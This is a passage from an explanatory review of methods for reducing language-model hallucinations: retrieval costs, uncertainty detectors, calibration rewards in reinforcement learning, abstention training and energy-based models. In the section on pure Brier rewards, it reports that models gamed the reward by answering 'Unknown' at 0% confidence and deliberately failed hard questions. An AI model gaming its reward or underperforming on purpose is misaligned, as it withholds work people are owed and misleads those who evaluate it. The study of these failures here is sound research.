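Both methods assume that documents covering the question exist, that the software can find them and that they are correct. The design of the reward experiments partly ensured this. For each training prompt, Chen and colleagues collected up to ten web pages in advance by searching for the text of a reference answer, and they discarded prompts that yielded fewer than three pages. Training therefore used questions that the web covers reasonably well, and the caution the model learned has to carry over to obscure ones.

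Retrieval needs no new training of the model, but every answer requires searches and extra text for the model to read. Checking answers afterwards adds to the cost. For ten HalluHard answers with about 120 claims, the search fees came to roughly 11 cents, on top of the charge for the judging model, and the whole check cost about a third as much as using OpenAI's web-search agent as the judge. The two postgraduates needed around ten hours for the same job. With a document-based reward, the extra computation happens during training. Chen and colleagues ran four copies of a 32-billion-parameter verifier on eight H100 processors. Checking each answer in a single pass was two to four times faster than checking claim by claim. The trained model then needs no documents to answer, and its shorter answers take slightly less computation to produce.

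On HalluHard, web search cut the average hallucination rate by half for Opus 4.5 and by 29% for GPT-5.2. The all-or-nothing reward cut the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over two tests. It also cut the share of short questions the model answered wrongly from 60.6% to 27.6%. These figures measure errors against documents, not contradictions between answers. Retrieval can increase such contradictions when two phrasings of a question bring up different passages.

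## Estimating uncertainty when the model answers

Checking every answer against documents takes time and money, and many of the answers would have been right without it. With an estimate of the model's uncertainty, a system can check only the doubtful answers, or decline to give them. Chen and colleagues retrained a model to act on its own uncertainty. Other methods measure a model's uncertainty from outside, without changing the model.

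### Four signs of uncertainty

Software can record the probability a model assigns to each token it generates. The usual summary is perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln(probability). Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 have a perplexity of about 1.7, and three tokens with probabilities of 1 have a perplexity of 1. Taking the average stops long answers from looking uncertain just because they are long. But perplexity can mix uncertainty about a fact with uncertainty about how to phrase it. If a model splits its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", each answer gets a low probability although all three mean the same.

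A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This requires only the model's text output, so it works with any model. Alternatively, the developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of the token "False". This requires access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so an answer that changes between attempts is probably a guess. SelfCheckGPT (2023) uses only the model's text output to measure how much the other answers support or contradict the first.

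Only the last approach needs full access to the model's internals. As the model processes text, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. Researchers collect the model's answers, label each one right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations.

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, argue that a model's activations contain more information about its uncertainty than its token probabilities or its answers do. The model computes its token probabilities from the activations, and those probabilities determine how its answers vary in meaning. Each step can lose information but can't add any. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a maths question, and its activations show signs of doubt that its answers don't. Information is harder to extract from activations,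 though, because a classifier has to learn from examples which of thousands of numbers matter.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the phrasing problem by measuring disagreement between meanings instead of words. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
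2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges this.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread among them.

The formula is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. The main version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. A simpler version uses each group's share of the ten answers, so it needs only text, and it performed about as well.

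One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D instead. Suppose six of ten answers give G12C, three give G12D and one names something else. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is highest when all ten answers differ, at ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). It is zero when all ten are identical, even if they are all wrong.

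The grouping step can go wrong too. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one attempt and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Long answers need extra work, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of their life. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked the original model each question three times. They then computed the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim.

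AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across five datasets and six models of the time, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording, 0.698 for asking the model a true-or-false question, and 0.687 for a simple classifier trained on activations.

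### Detectors since 2024

Semantic entropy no longer leads in every comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on the same answers across 17 datasets, including questions, maths, code and summaries. The table gives AUROC in per cent for two of the paper's models, averaged over eight question-answering datasets. SAPLMA and MIND are classifiers trained on activations.

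| Detector | Extra answers needed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 76.0 | 67.2 |
| "Is this answer true?" | 1 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 5 | 73.7 | 62.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| MIND | 0 | 77.5 | 78.3 |

The classifiers do best here, and they need only the answer the model has already written. Perplexity, which takes almost no extra computation, beats semantic entropy on both models. The set-up may explain some of that gap, since Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and adapted several methods to fit a common test. On maths, semantic entropy scored 51 with the Llama model, no better than chance. This may be because two worked solutions seldom imply each other line by line, even when they end in the same number.

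Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results for sampling in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. They tested 21 methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Deg and EigV, two methods that compare repeated answers, performed best overall. Both measure the similarity of every pair of answers on a continuous scale, so a date and a year can count as a near match. Li and colleagues tested neither method, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Sampling may work well with a better measure of agreement than strict grouping.

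The classifiers also had an advantage in the OpenHalDet comparison, because Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another part of the same dataset. In a smaller run with at most 100 examples per dataset, SAPLMA averaged 58 on four datasets, down from about 72 with full training data. Perplexity scored 77 in the small run. These figures are rough because there were so few test examples, but a classifier clearly needs many labelled answers. Those answers also have to come from questions like the ones users will ask. Farquhar and colleagues found that their own classifier did worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

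A classifier may respond to things that have nothing to do with truth. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put unrelated sentences or random characters before a statement, and classifiers of this kind often changed their estimate of whether it was true. Answer length may also be a confounder. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which length alone predicted errors surprisingly well. The detector in that paper also avoids repeated sampling, using the whole distribution of the model's uncertainty over the tokens of one answer, whereas perplexity keeps only an average.

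### From a score to a decision

An uncertainty score is useful only once a developer chooses a threshold for acting on it. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly, and the system computes the semantic entropy for each question. These scores have an AUROC of about 0.79, the average that Farquhar and colleagues measured.

| Answer if entropy is | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
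|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| 1.0 or less | 850 | 660 | 190 | 78% |
| 0.6 or less | 695 | 580 | 115 | 83% |
| 0 | 480 | 430 | 50 | 90% |

The first cut, at 1.0, removes 110 wrong answers and only 40 right ones. Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 removes another 75 wrong answers and 80 right ones, and lowering it to 0 removes 65 more wrong answers and 150 right ones. The best cutoff depends on how much harm a mistake does. Under the threshold scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, a cutoff of 1.0 scores highest if a mistake loses one point, and a cutoff of 0 scores highest if it loses three. No cutoff removes the last 50 errors, because the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times.

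An uncertain system can search for information before it abstains. In the example, it could answer from memory when all ten attempts agree and search for the other 520 questions. If its answers still disagree once the retrieved documents are in the prompt, it could then abstain. This would avoid almost half the searches needed to look up every question, but the system would not search for the 50 questions on which all ten attempts give the same wrong answer. Liang and colleagues list other responses, such as asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question or going back over the model's reasoning.

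A developer needs labelled questions to set the uncertainty threshold and must set it again for each new model. Ou and colleagues found that larger models get lower uncertainty scores across the methods they tested, so a threshold chosen for a small model may let through too many wrong answers from a large one.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) study unanimous errors like the 50 in the example. They tested 16 openly available models on eight benchmarks and varied the prompt without changing what it asked, since a model that knows the answer should give it every time. Depending on the benchmark, they changed the example questions in the prompt or their order, shuffled the answer options, or paraphrased the text.

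Many individual answers changed between versions of the prompt, even though overall accuracy barely did. The researchers call this *prompt multiplicity* and measure it by ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across 20 orderings of the options, but its ambiguity was 61%. Most of the other models had an ambiguity between 50% and 70%. This doesn't mean the models were guessing on more than half the questions, because a question counts as ambiguous even if the model gives the same answer in 19 orderings and a different one in the twentieth.

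Ganesh and colleagues also computed the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer, to separate guesses from stable answers. They counted a question as consistent if this probability was at least 0.8. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, were consistent, whereas many on Med-HALT were random. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat, although Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. Errors copied from training text should repeat in this way.

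Consistent errors can do more harm than inconsistent ones. One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed, which would warn a doctor who asked twice that the answer was unreliable. Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested what detectors respond to, using perplexity, entropy over the answer options, a yes-or-no question to the model about its own answer, and a comparison of activations with and without the answer. For each of the 16 models, they averaged each detector's scores separately over right and wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. The table shows how many detectors had a difference at the 5% significance level.

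| Benchmark | Right vs. wrong | Consistent vs. inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the techniques detect consistency and not correctness, which is too strong as a general claim. The TruthfulQA results support it well, but on the other two benchmarks most detectors also separated right answers from wrong ones.

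The last experiment added retrieval from Wikipedia. This made more answers both correct and consistent, but it also turned many consistent errors into inconsistent ones. Different paraphrases of a question retrieved different documents. For Llama3-8B-Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, the retrieved document changed with the wording on 73% of the questions with inconsistent answers, compared with 27% of those with consistently correct answers. On FEVER, the other benchmark, the figures were 93% and 88%, so unstable retrieval explains much less of the inconsistency there. In one case, the model without retrieval nearly always gave 1992 as the year a bar owner retired. With retrieval, it gave the correct year, 1989, but only when the paraphrase retrieved the right page. This is arguably an improvement despite the lower consistency, because a check for disagreement can now catch the error.

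### What defenders of sampling can reply

None of the four detectors in this study samples repeated answers from the model. One of them, SelfCheck, borrows the idea of SelfCheckGPT but asks the model a single question instead of sampling. All the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the models had at most 30 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging each detector's scores over a whole benchmark also discards much of the information the scores could provide about single answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about semantic entropy itself.

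Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, their word for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and stated that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Their AUROC of 0.79 measures how well the method separates correct answers from incorrect ones when the errors include both arbitrary and consistent ones. A detector of inconsistency can reach that figure only if many errors are inconsistent. The method could also cover prompt multiplicity by sampling answers to several wordings of the question, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest as a form of cross-examination.

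These replies support using sampling to catch guesses, but not to catch misconceptions. In the OpenHalDet results for Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 71 on TriviaQA, which has ordinary trivia questions, and only 55 on TruthfulQA. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT dropped from 92 to 67. SAPLMA also fell, from 92 to 77, but stayed well above chance. A classifier trained on answers labeled right or wrong gets information from outside the model that resampling can't supply. Part of SAPLMA's success may come from learning to recognize typical TruthfulQA trick questions, in which case it would do less well on misconceptions elsewhere.

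### What uncertainty estimates assume, cost and achieve

All these methods assume that a model's errors come with some detectable sign of uncertainty. Sampling detects this uncertainty only if the model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Activation classifiers can work even when the answers agree, but they assume that the training labels are correct and that future questions resemble the training examples.

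None of the methods requires retraining the language model. Li and colleagues timed the extra work for up to 100 questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor. Perplexity and SAPLMA took about 5 seconds, asking the model a true-or-false question took 174, and semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT took about 440. These times appear to exclude generating the original answer, which every method needs. With that included, answering with five extra samples takes roughly six times as much computation as answering once, a much smaller difference than the one between 5 and 440 seconds.

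On Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in OpenHalDet, MIND had an average AUROC of about 80 across seven datasets, compared with 72 for perplexity and 62 for semantic entropy. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, so the number of errors the detector prevents depends on the threshold and on how many correct answers the developer is willing to lose. Sampling several answers also exposes contradictions between them, but it doesn't stop the model from contradicting itself.

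## Training models to state confidence accurately or abstain

The detectors in the previous section do not change the model, and developers need labelled questions to turn their scores into decisions. A model could instead state how likely its answer is to be right. If that number were well calibrated, users could set their own minimum, which might be 30% for a quiz player and 99% for a pharmacist. Models usually state numbers that are far too high, so several research groups have made the accuracy of these numbers part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

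### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The Brier score is the average of (p − v)², where p is the stated confidence and v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better on both measures.

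Suppose three models answer the same 20 questions and each gets 12 right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on ten answers (nine right), 30% on the other ten (three right) | 0 | 0.15 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The third is just as well calibrated, and its confidence also separates correct answers from incorrect ones, which lowers its Brier score.

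The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, a model that states p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term disappears when p = q. The second depends only on how uncertain the answer is, and honest reporting can't reduce it.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to confidence

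Kalai and colleagues showed that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. This grading also leaves stated confidence out of the reward. A right answer earns 1 point whether the stated confidence is 55% or 99%, so training never corrects inflated confidence, while concentrating the model's outputs on the answers that scored.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on maths problems. The trained model solved 67% of the test problems but stated an average confidence of 99%. Its average confidence was already about 95% before training, so the reward made existing overconfidence slightly worse.

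In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect when they trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model got more answers right. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

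### From a threshold rule to a reward

The threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, began by applying this rule directly. They drew a random t for each training question, put it in the prompt and graded the model by the rule. This failed because Qwen3-4B abstained about as often whatever threshold the prompt gave, and it abstained too much even at t = 0, where abstaining never scores higher than answering.

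They then removed the threshold from the prompt. The model always gives an answer and a confidence p, and software shows the answer if p exceeds the threshold t and otherwise abstains for the model. The same response can then be graded at every threshold, and the reward is the average of the grades.

To find that average, first multiply the rule by (1 − t). A right answer now earns 1 − t, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t. At any given threshold this doesn't change whether answering is worthwhile, and it stops the penalty from growing without limit as t approaches 1. Now let t range evenly from 0 to 1. The model answers only where t is below p, so only that stretch counts:

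- For a right answer, the average is ∫₀ᵖ (1 − t) dt = p − p²/2.
- For a wrong answer, it is ∫₀ᵖ (−t) dt = −p²/2.

Both cases fit one formula:

pv − p²/2 = ½(2pv − p²)

Wu and colleagues scale the rule slightly differently, which doubles the result to 2pv − p². If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence, p, equals the probability of being right, q. If that probability is 60%, stating 60% earns an expected 0.36 points, while stating either 100% or 20% earns 0.20. The highest attainable expected score, q², rises with q, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

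Because v is either 0 or 1, 2pv − p² equals v − (p − v)², which is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward minus the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues had already built this reward by adding the penalty to the right-or-wrong reward, and proved that it favours both accuracy and calibration.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For many of the questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed to answer, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They trained another copy on 15,000 maths problems. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competition maths and tested it on the AIME exam and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems.

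| Model and test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| | with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| | with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | right-or-wrong | 60.8% | 0.30 |
| | with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, BeyondAIME | right-or-wrong | 36.1% | 0.56 |
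| | with Brier penalty | 39.5% | 0.18 |

(Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version of calibration error, so the figures are comparable only within each study.)

Calibration improved greatly and accuracy barely fell. The models in the table always give an answer, but Wu and colleagues tested what would happen if software withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%. They counted showing a right answer or withholding a wrong one as a success. On BeyondAIME, the model with right-or-wrong training succeeded on 39% of problems, barely above its accuracy. The model trained with the Brier penalty succeeded on 78%, so it must have withheld at least 38 wrong answers per 100 problems.

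Wu and colleagues also report that their small model beats GPT-5 at estimating uncertainty, which holds for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.90 against 0.71) but not for calibration. GPT-5 had a slightly lower calibration error, at 0.16, and solved 68% of the problems.

Other ways of estimating confidence did about as well as stated confidence on the subject used in training. Some reinforcement learning procedures train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the critic's prediction at the end of an answer estimates the chance that it is right. On BeyondAIME, the critic reached a calibration error of 0.06, lower than for any stated confidence. Damani and colleagues tried a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that judges finished answers. On maths, it matched the new reward in calibration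 (0.10) and beat it in AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). The main advantage of stated confidence here is that it needs only one model.

### Why a pure Brier reward makes a model give up

Tan and colleagues tested many rewards, including one for calibration alone. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B on a version of HotpotQA with passages removed. GPT-OSS-20B judged which answers were abstentions.

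| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.5% | 0.43 | 13% |
| v (right-or-wrong) | 43.7% | 0.38 | 3% |
| v − (p − v)² | 41.7% | 0.15 | 13% |
| v − 2(p − v)² | 37.0% | 0.13 | 29% |
| −(p − v)² (Brier alone) | 1.0% | 0.007 | 94% |

A second judging model confirmed the collapse in the last row, with an even higher abstention rate of 97%. Qwen2.5-3B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B also fell to zero or near-zero accuracy under the same reward, and Qwen3-4B did so again on maths.

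The cause is the term q(1 − q) in the expected Brier score. A model with a 60% chance of being right (q = 0.6) loses 0.24 points on average, even if it reports a confidence of exactly 60%. This loss is zero only when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and a certainly wrong answer is much easier to produce. The grader counts "Unknown" as wrong, so a model that writes "Unknown" with 0% confidence gets the maximum score every time. Its calibration error is also almost zero, because its stated confidence nearly matches its accuracy.

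Adding the right-or-wrong reward removes this incentive, provided the Brier penalty isn't too heavy. If the penalty has weight k, an honest model can expect

q − k · q(1 − q)

With k = 1 this is q², which is never negative. With k = 2 it is q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is below one half, so a model does better by deliberately failing every question it would probably get wrong.

Tan and colleagues observed this selective giving up. With k = 2, Gemma abstained on 11% of easy questions and 67% of hard ones, compared with 0.2% and 3% with k = 1. Its accuracy on the hard questions was 7% with k = 2 and 21% with k = 1. In eight attempts at one question, Qwen2.5-3B twice answered "Hog" with a confidence of 60% or 70% and gave up the other six times with a confidence of 0%. But the same reward did not harm Qwen2.5-3B on one set of maths problems, so a model doesn't always learn to give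 up when doing so would earn more reward.

Tan and colleagues prove a general test for such rewards. The reward must be a proper scoring rule, and at a confidence near zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails because a right answer at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With k = 1, both earn 0. Any average of the threshold rule over different thresholds also passes, however the thresholds are weighted. A full-strength logarithmic penalty fails because the penalty for a right answer at 0% confidence has no limit, but a weaker version that keeps confidence slightly away from zero caused no collapse.

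A reward can pass the test and still train a model poorly. If we leave out the factor (1 − t) in the derivation above, a right answer earns p and a wrong one earns p + ln(1 − p), which severely penalises confident mistakes. This reward passes, but Qwen2.5-3B trained with it reached only 26% accuracy on a set of difficult maths problems, compared with 41% for v − (p − v)². Tan and colleagues suggest that severe penalties favour low-confidence answers early in training. These are less often right, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

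The safe reward also gives models little incentive to attempt very hard questions. At q = 0.1, an honest attempt is worth 0.01 points. On questions with both key passages missing, Qwen3-4B abstained 25% of the time under the safe reward and 6% under the right-or-wrong reward, with accuracy of 19% and 21% respectively. Many users would prefer "not enough information" to a guess here, but the safe reward can't reflect that preference because it scores every abstention as a wrong answer.

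### Giving abstention its own reward

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, let the model say "I don't know" and reward it when that is the sensible response. The model reads five Wikipedia passages and then gives a short answer or abstains. Its confidence, c, is the average probability of the tokens in its answer, so it doesn't have to state a number. An answer earns

2v − 1 − ½(c − v)²

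which is between 0.5 and 1 for a right answer and between −1.5 and −1 for a wrong one.

The reward for abstaining depends on how well the model does when it answers the same question. During training, the model makes 32 attempts at each question. The software uses the attempts that give an answer to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%. If one answer is right and seven are wrong, that probability is 98%, and every abstention earns 0.48. If seven are right and one is wrong, every abstention earns −0.48.

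A wrong answer therefore never earns more than an abstention, which never earns more than a right answer. The design can still leave a model too cautious. If the model abstains on all 32 attempts at a question, every attempt gets the same reward, and nothing pushes the model to start answering that question again.

The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. We can calculate these percentages from the published scores.

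| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (told to abstain if unsure) | 27.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 |
| Fixed reward (1 right, 0 abstain, −1 wrong) | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 |

Compared with the untrained model, CalibraRL reduced wrong answers by two thirds and right answers by only one point. Calibration error on the questions it answered fell from 0.32 to 0.19. It gave about 7 points fewer wrong answers than the fixed reward but also 7 points fewer right ones, so it is better only if wrong answers are weighted more heavily than right ones. Its advantage was clearer on Qwen2.5-7B, where right answers minus wrong ones averaged 20.9 points over three datasets, against 15.4 for the fixed reward.

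The calibration penalty contributed little. Without it, Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 68.7% to 67.3%, averaged over the three datasets. Accuracy was 53.8% with the right-or-wrong reward and 64.6% with the fixed reward, so most of the improvement came from rewarding abstentions more than mistakes.

### New subjects and longer answers

Calibration only partly carries over to new subjects. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA that had a calibration error of 0.03 on that dataset and 0.21 on six others. Their maths model had an error of 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other subjects. Both were much better calibrated on new subjects than models trained only on whether their answers were right or wrong, which had errors of 0.46 and 0.49.

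A model's ability to rank its answers by confidence seems to transfer better than the accuracy of its stated percentages. The HotpotQA model's AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, so its confidence scores ranked answers about equally well, but the percentages no longer matched the difficulty of the questions. A developer could probably correct much of this mismatch with a modest set of labelled questions from the new subject.

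Wu and colleagues also gave their maths model a harder test, SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts. Training had reduced its calibration error on these from 0.82 to 0.46 and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70. They conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. The higher AUROC supports this, but the model was still far too confident. It answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, so stating 6% confidence every time would have given a calibration error near zero. The critic, which had done best on maths, had a calibration error of 0.67.

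Abstention also transfers unevenly between datasets. After CalibraRL training on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B gave more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA itself, right answers exceeded wrong ones by 5 points.

Long answers are harder because a single confidence score doesn't identify which part is doubtful. Wu and colleagues had their model divide each maths solution into steps and state a confidence for each. They had a reference only for the final answer, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number for the reward. One way is to multiply them. Ten steps at 80% then give 11% for the whole solution, which may be a fair estimate for a hard problem even when 80% is much too high for the faulty steps. The alternative is to use the lowest confidence, so the model can give the whole solution 11% only by giving its weakest step 11%.

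GPT-5 then judged the individual steps on BeyondAIME. Taking the lowest confidence cut the calibration error for steps from 0.46 to 0.26, and multiplying the confidences cut it to 0.31. This works because a maths solution leads to one final answer. A biography has no final answer to check, and a false date in one sentence doesn't make the next sentence wrong. A reward for biographies would need a verdict on every claim, perhaps from the document checks that Chen and colleagues used. None of the four studies tests this, and CalibraRL's answers are at most 16 tokens long.

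### What confidence training assumes, costs and achieves

The method's main assumption is that every training question has a reference answer, because v can't be computed without one. The model learns to predict whether its answer will match the reference, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA, so a correct answer in different words could count as an error and teach the model to assign it low confidence. A misconception in the reference answers would teach the model to state that misconception with high confidence. The method therefore suits maths and short factual questions much better than subjects where experts disagree or nobody has written down the answers.

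The new reward adds almost no computation to ordinary reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues needed between 20 hours and three days for each run of their 3-billion-parameter model on part of one H100 processor. They had to repeat a few runs because Qwen2.5-3B stated a confidence of about 10 out of 100 even when it described itself as certain, probably because it treated the scale as running from 0 to 10. Answers get longer when the model explains its doubts. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the average length rose from 92 tokens to 249. Leaving out the explanation reduced it to 113 but raised calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09. CalibraRL adds no computation when the model answers.

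In experiments by Damani and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, replacing the right-or-wrong reward with 2pv − p² lowered calibration error by 0.16 to 0.38 and changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points on the subjects used in training. The number of wrong answers a user sees depends on the confidence threshold the user sets.

This reward scores each answer separately, so it doesn't directly penalise contradictions between answers. A model might answer "1867" with 70% confidence in one attempt and "1863" with 60% in another, even though the probabilities of two incompatible answers can't total more than 100%. Damani and colleagues added up their model's confidence in different answers to the same question and found totals close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets the totals were often higher, though closer to 100% than after training that rewarded only correctness.

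## Energy-based models: scoring a whole answer at once

Unlike confidence rewards, an energy-based model can penalise contradictions between answers directly. It gives a single number, the energy, to a whole answer or to several answers together, and the energy is lower when the parts fit together better. For example, it can give a low energy to the answers "1867" for Marie Curie's birth year and "36" for her age at the end of 1903, but a high energy to "1867" and "40", even though each answer looks plausible by itself.

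### From energies to probabilities

An energy function E gives a number to every possible answer x. It implies a probability for each one:

p(x) = e^(−E(x)/T) / Z

The temperature, T, sets how much differences in energy affect the probabilities. Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only two answers are possible, with energies of 2 and 0.5, their values of e^(−E/T) at T = 1 are 0.135 and 0.607, so their probabilities are 18% and 82%.

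Nobody can compute Z for real text, because it sums over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 answers of 20 tokens. An ordinary language model avoids this sum by choosing one token at a time, so that only the probabilities for the next token have to add up to 1. Twenty steps involve a million terms in total.

Choosing one token at a time can miss the most probable whole answer. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives an example in which token A begins one complete answer with a probability of 0.4, and token B begins three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. A program that always takes the most likely next token picks B, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and ends up with an answer half as likely as A's. B is still the better choice if its three answers are different wordings of the same fact, because that fact then has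 a total probability of 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues group answers by meaning for the same reason.

Z is the same for every answer, so comparing two answers doesn't require it. Samplers use this to move from one answer to another. They start from any answer and repeatedly propose a change. If each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, they always accept a change that lowers the energy, and accept one that raises it by d with probability e^(−d/T). At T = 1, a move from an energy of 0.5 to 2 has a 22% chance of being accepted. After enough steps, the sampler visits each answer with a frequency close to its probability.

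Langevin steps are faster, but they work only if the candidate is a list of numbers:

new x = x − η · (gradient of E at x) + √(2η) · random noise

The gradient points in the direction where energy rises fastest, so the step goes the other way. If E(x) = (x − 3)²/2, x = 5 and the step size η is 0.1, the gradient is 2 and x moves to 4.8, plus random noise that is typically around 0.45 in size. The noise helps the search escape from shallow dips in the energy. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so researchers apply these steps to embeddings or other lists of numbers inside a model.

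### What training teaches the energy

The direct way to train an energy function is to lower the energy of real examples and raise the energy of samples from the model itself. This is slow because every training step needs new samples. Noise-contrastive estimation avoids that by mixing real texts with fakes from another program and training the energy function to tell them apart. If there are K fakes for each real text, and E measures energy relative to the program that writes the fakes, then

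P(x is real) = 1 / (1 + K · e^(E(x)))

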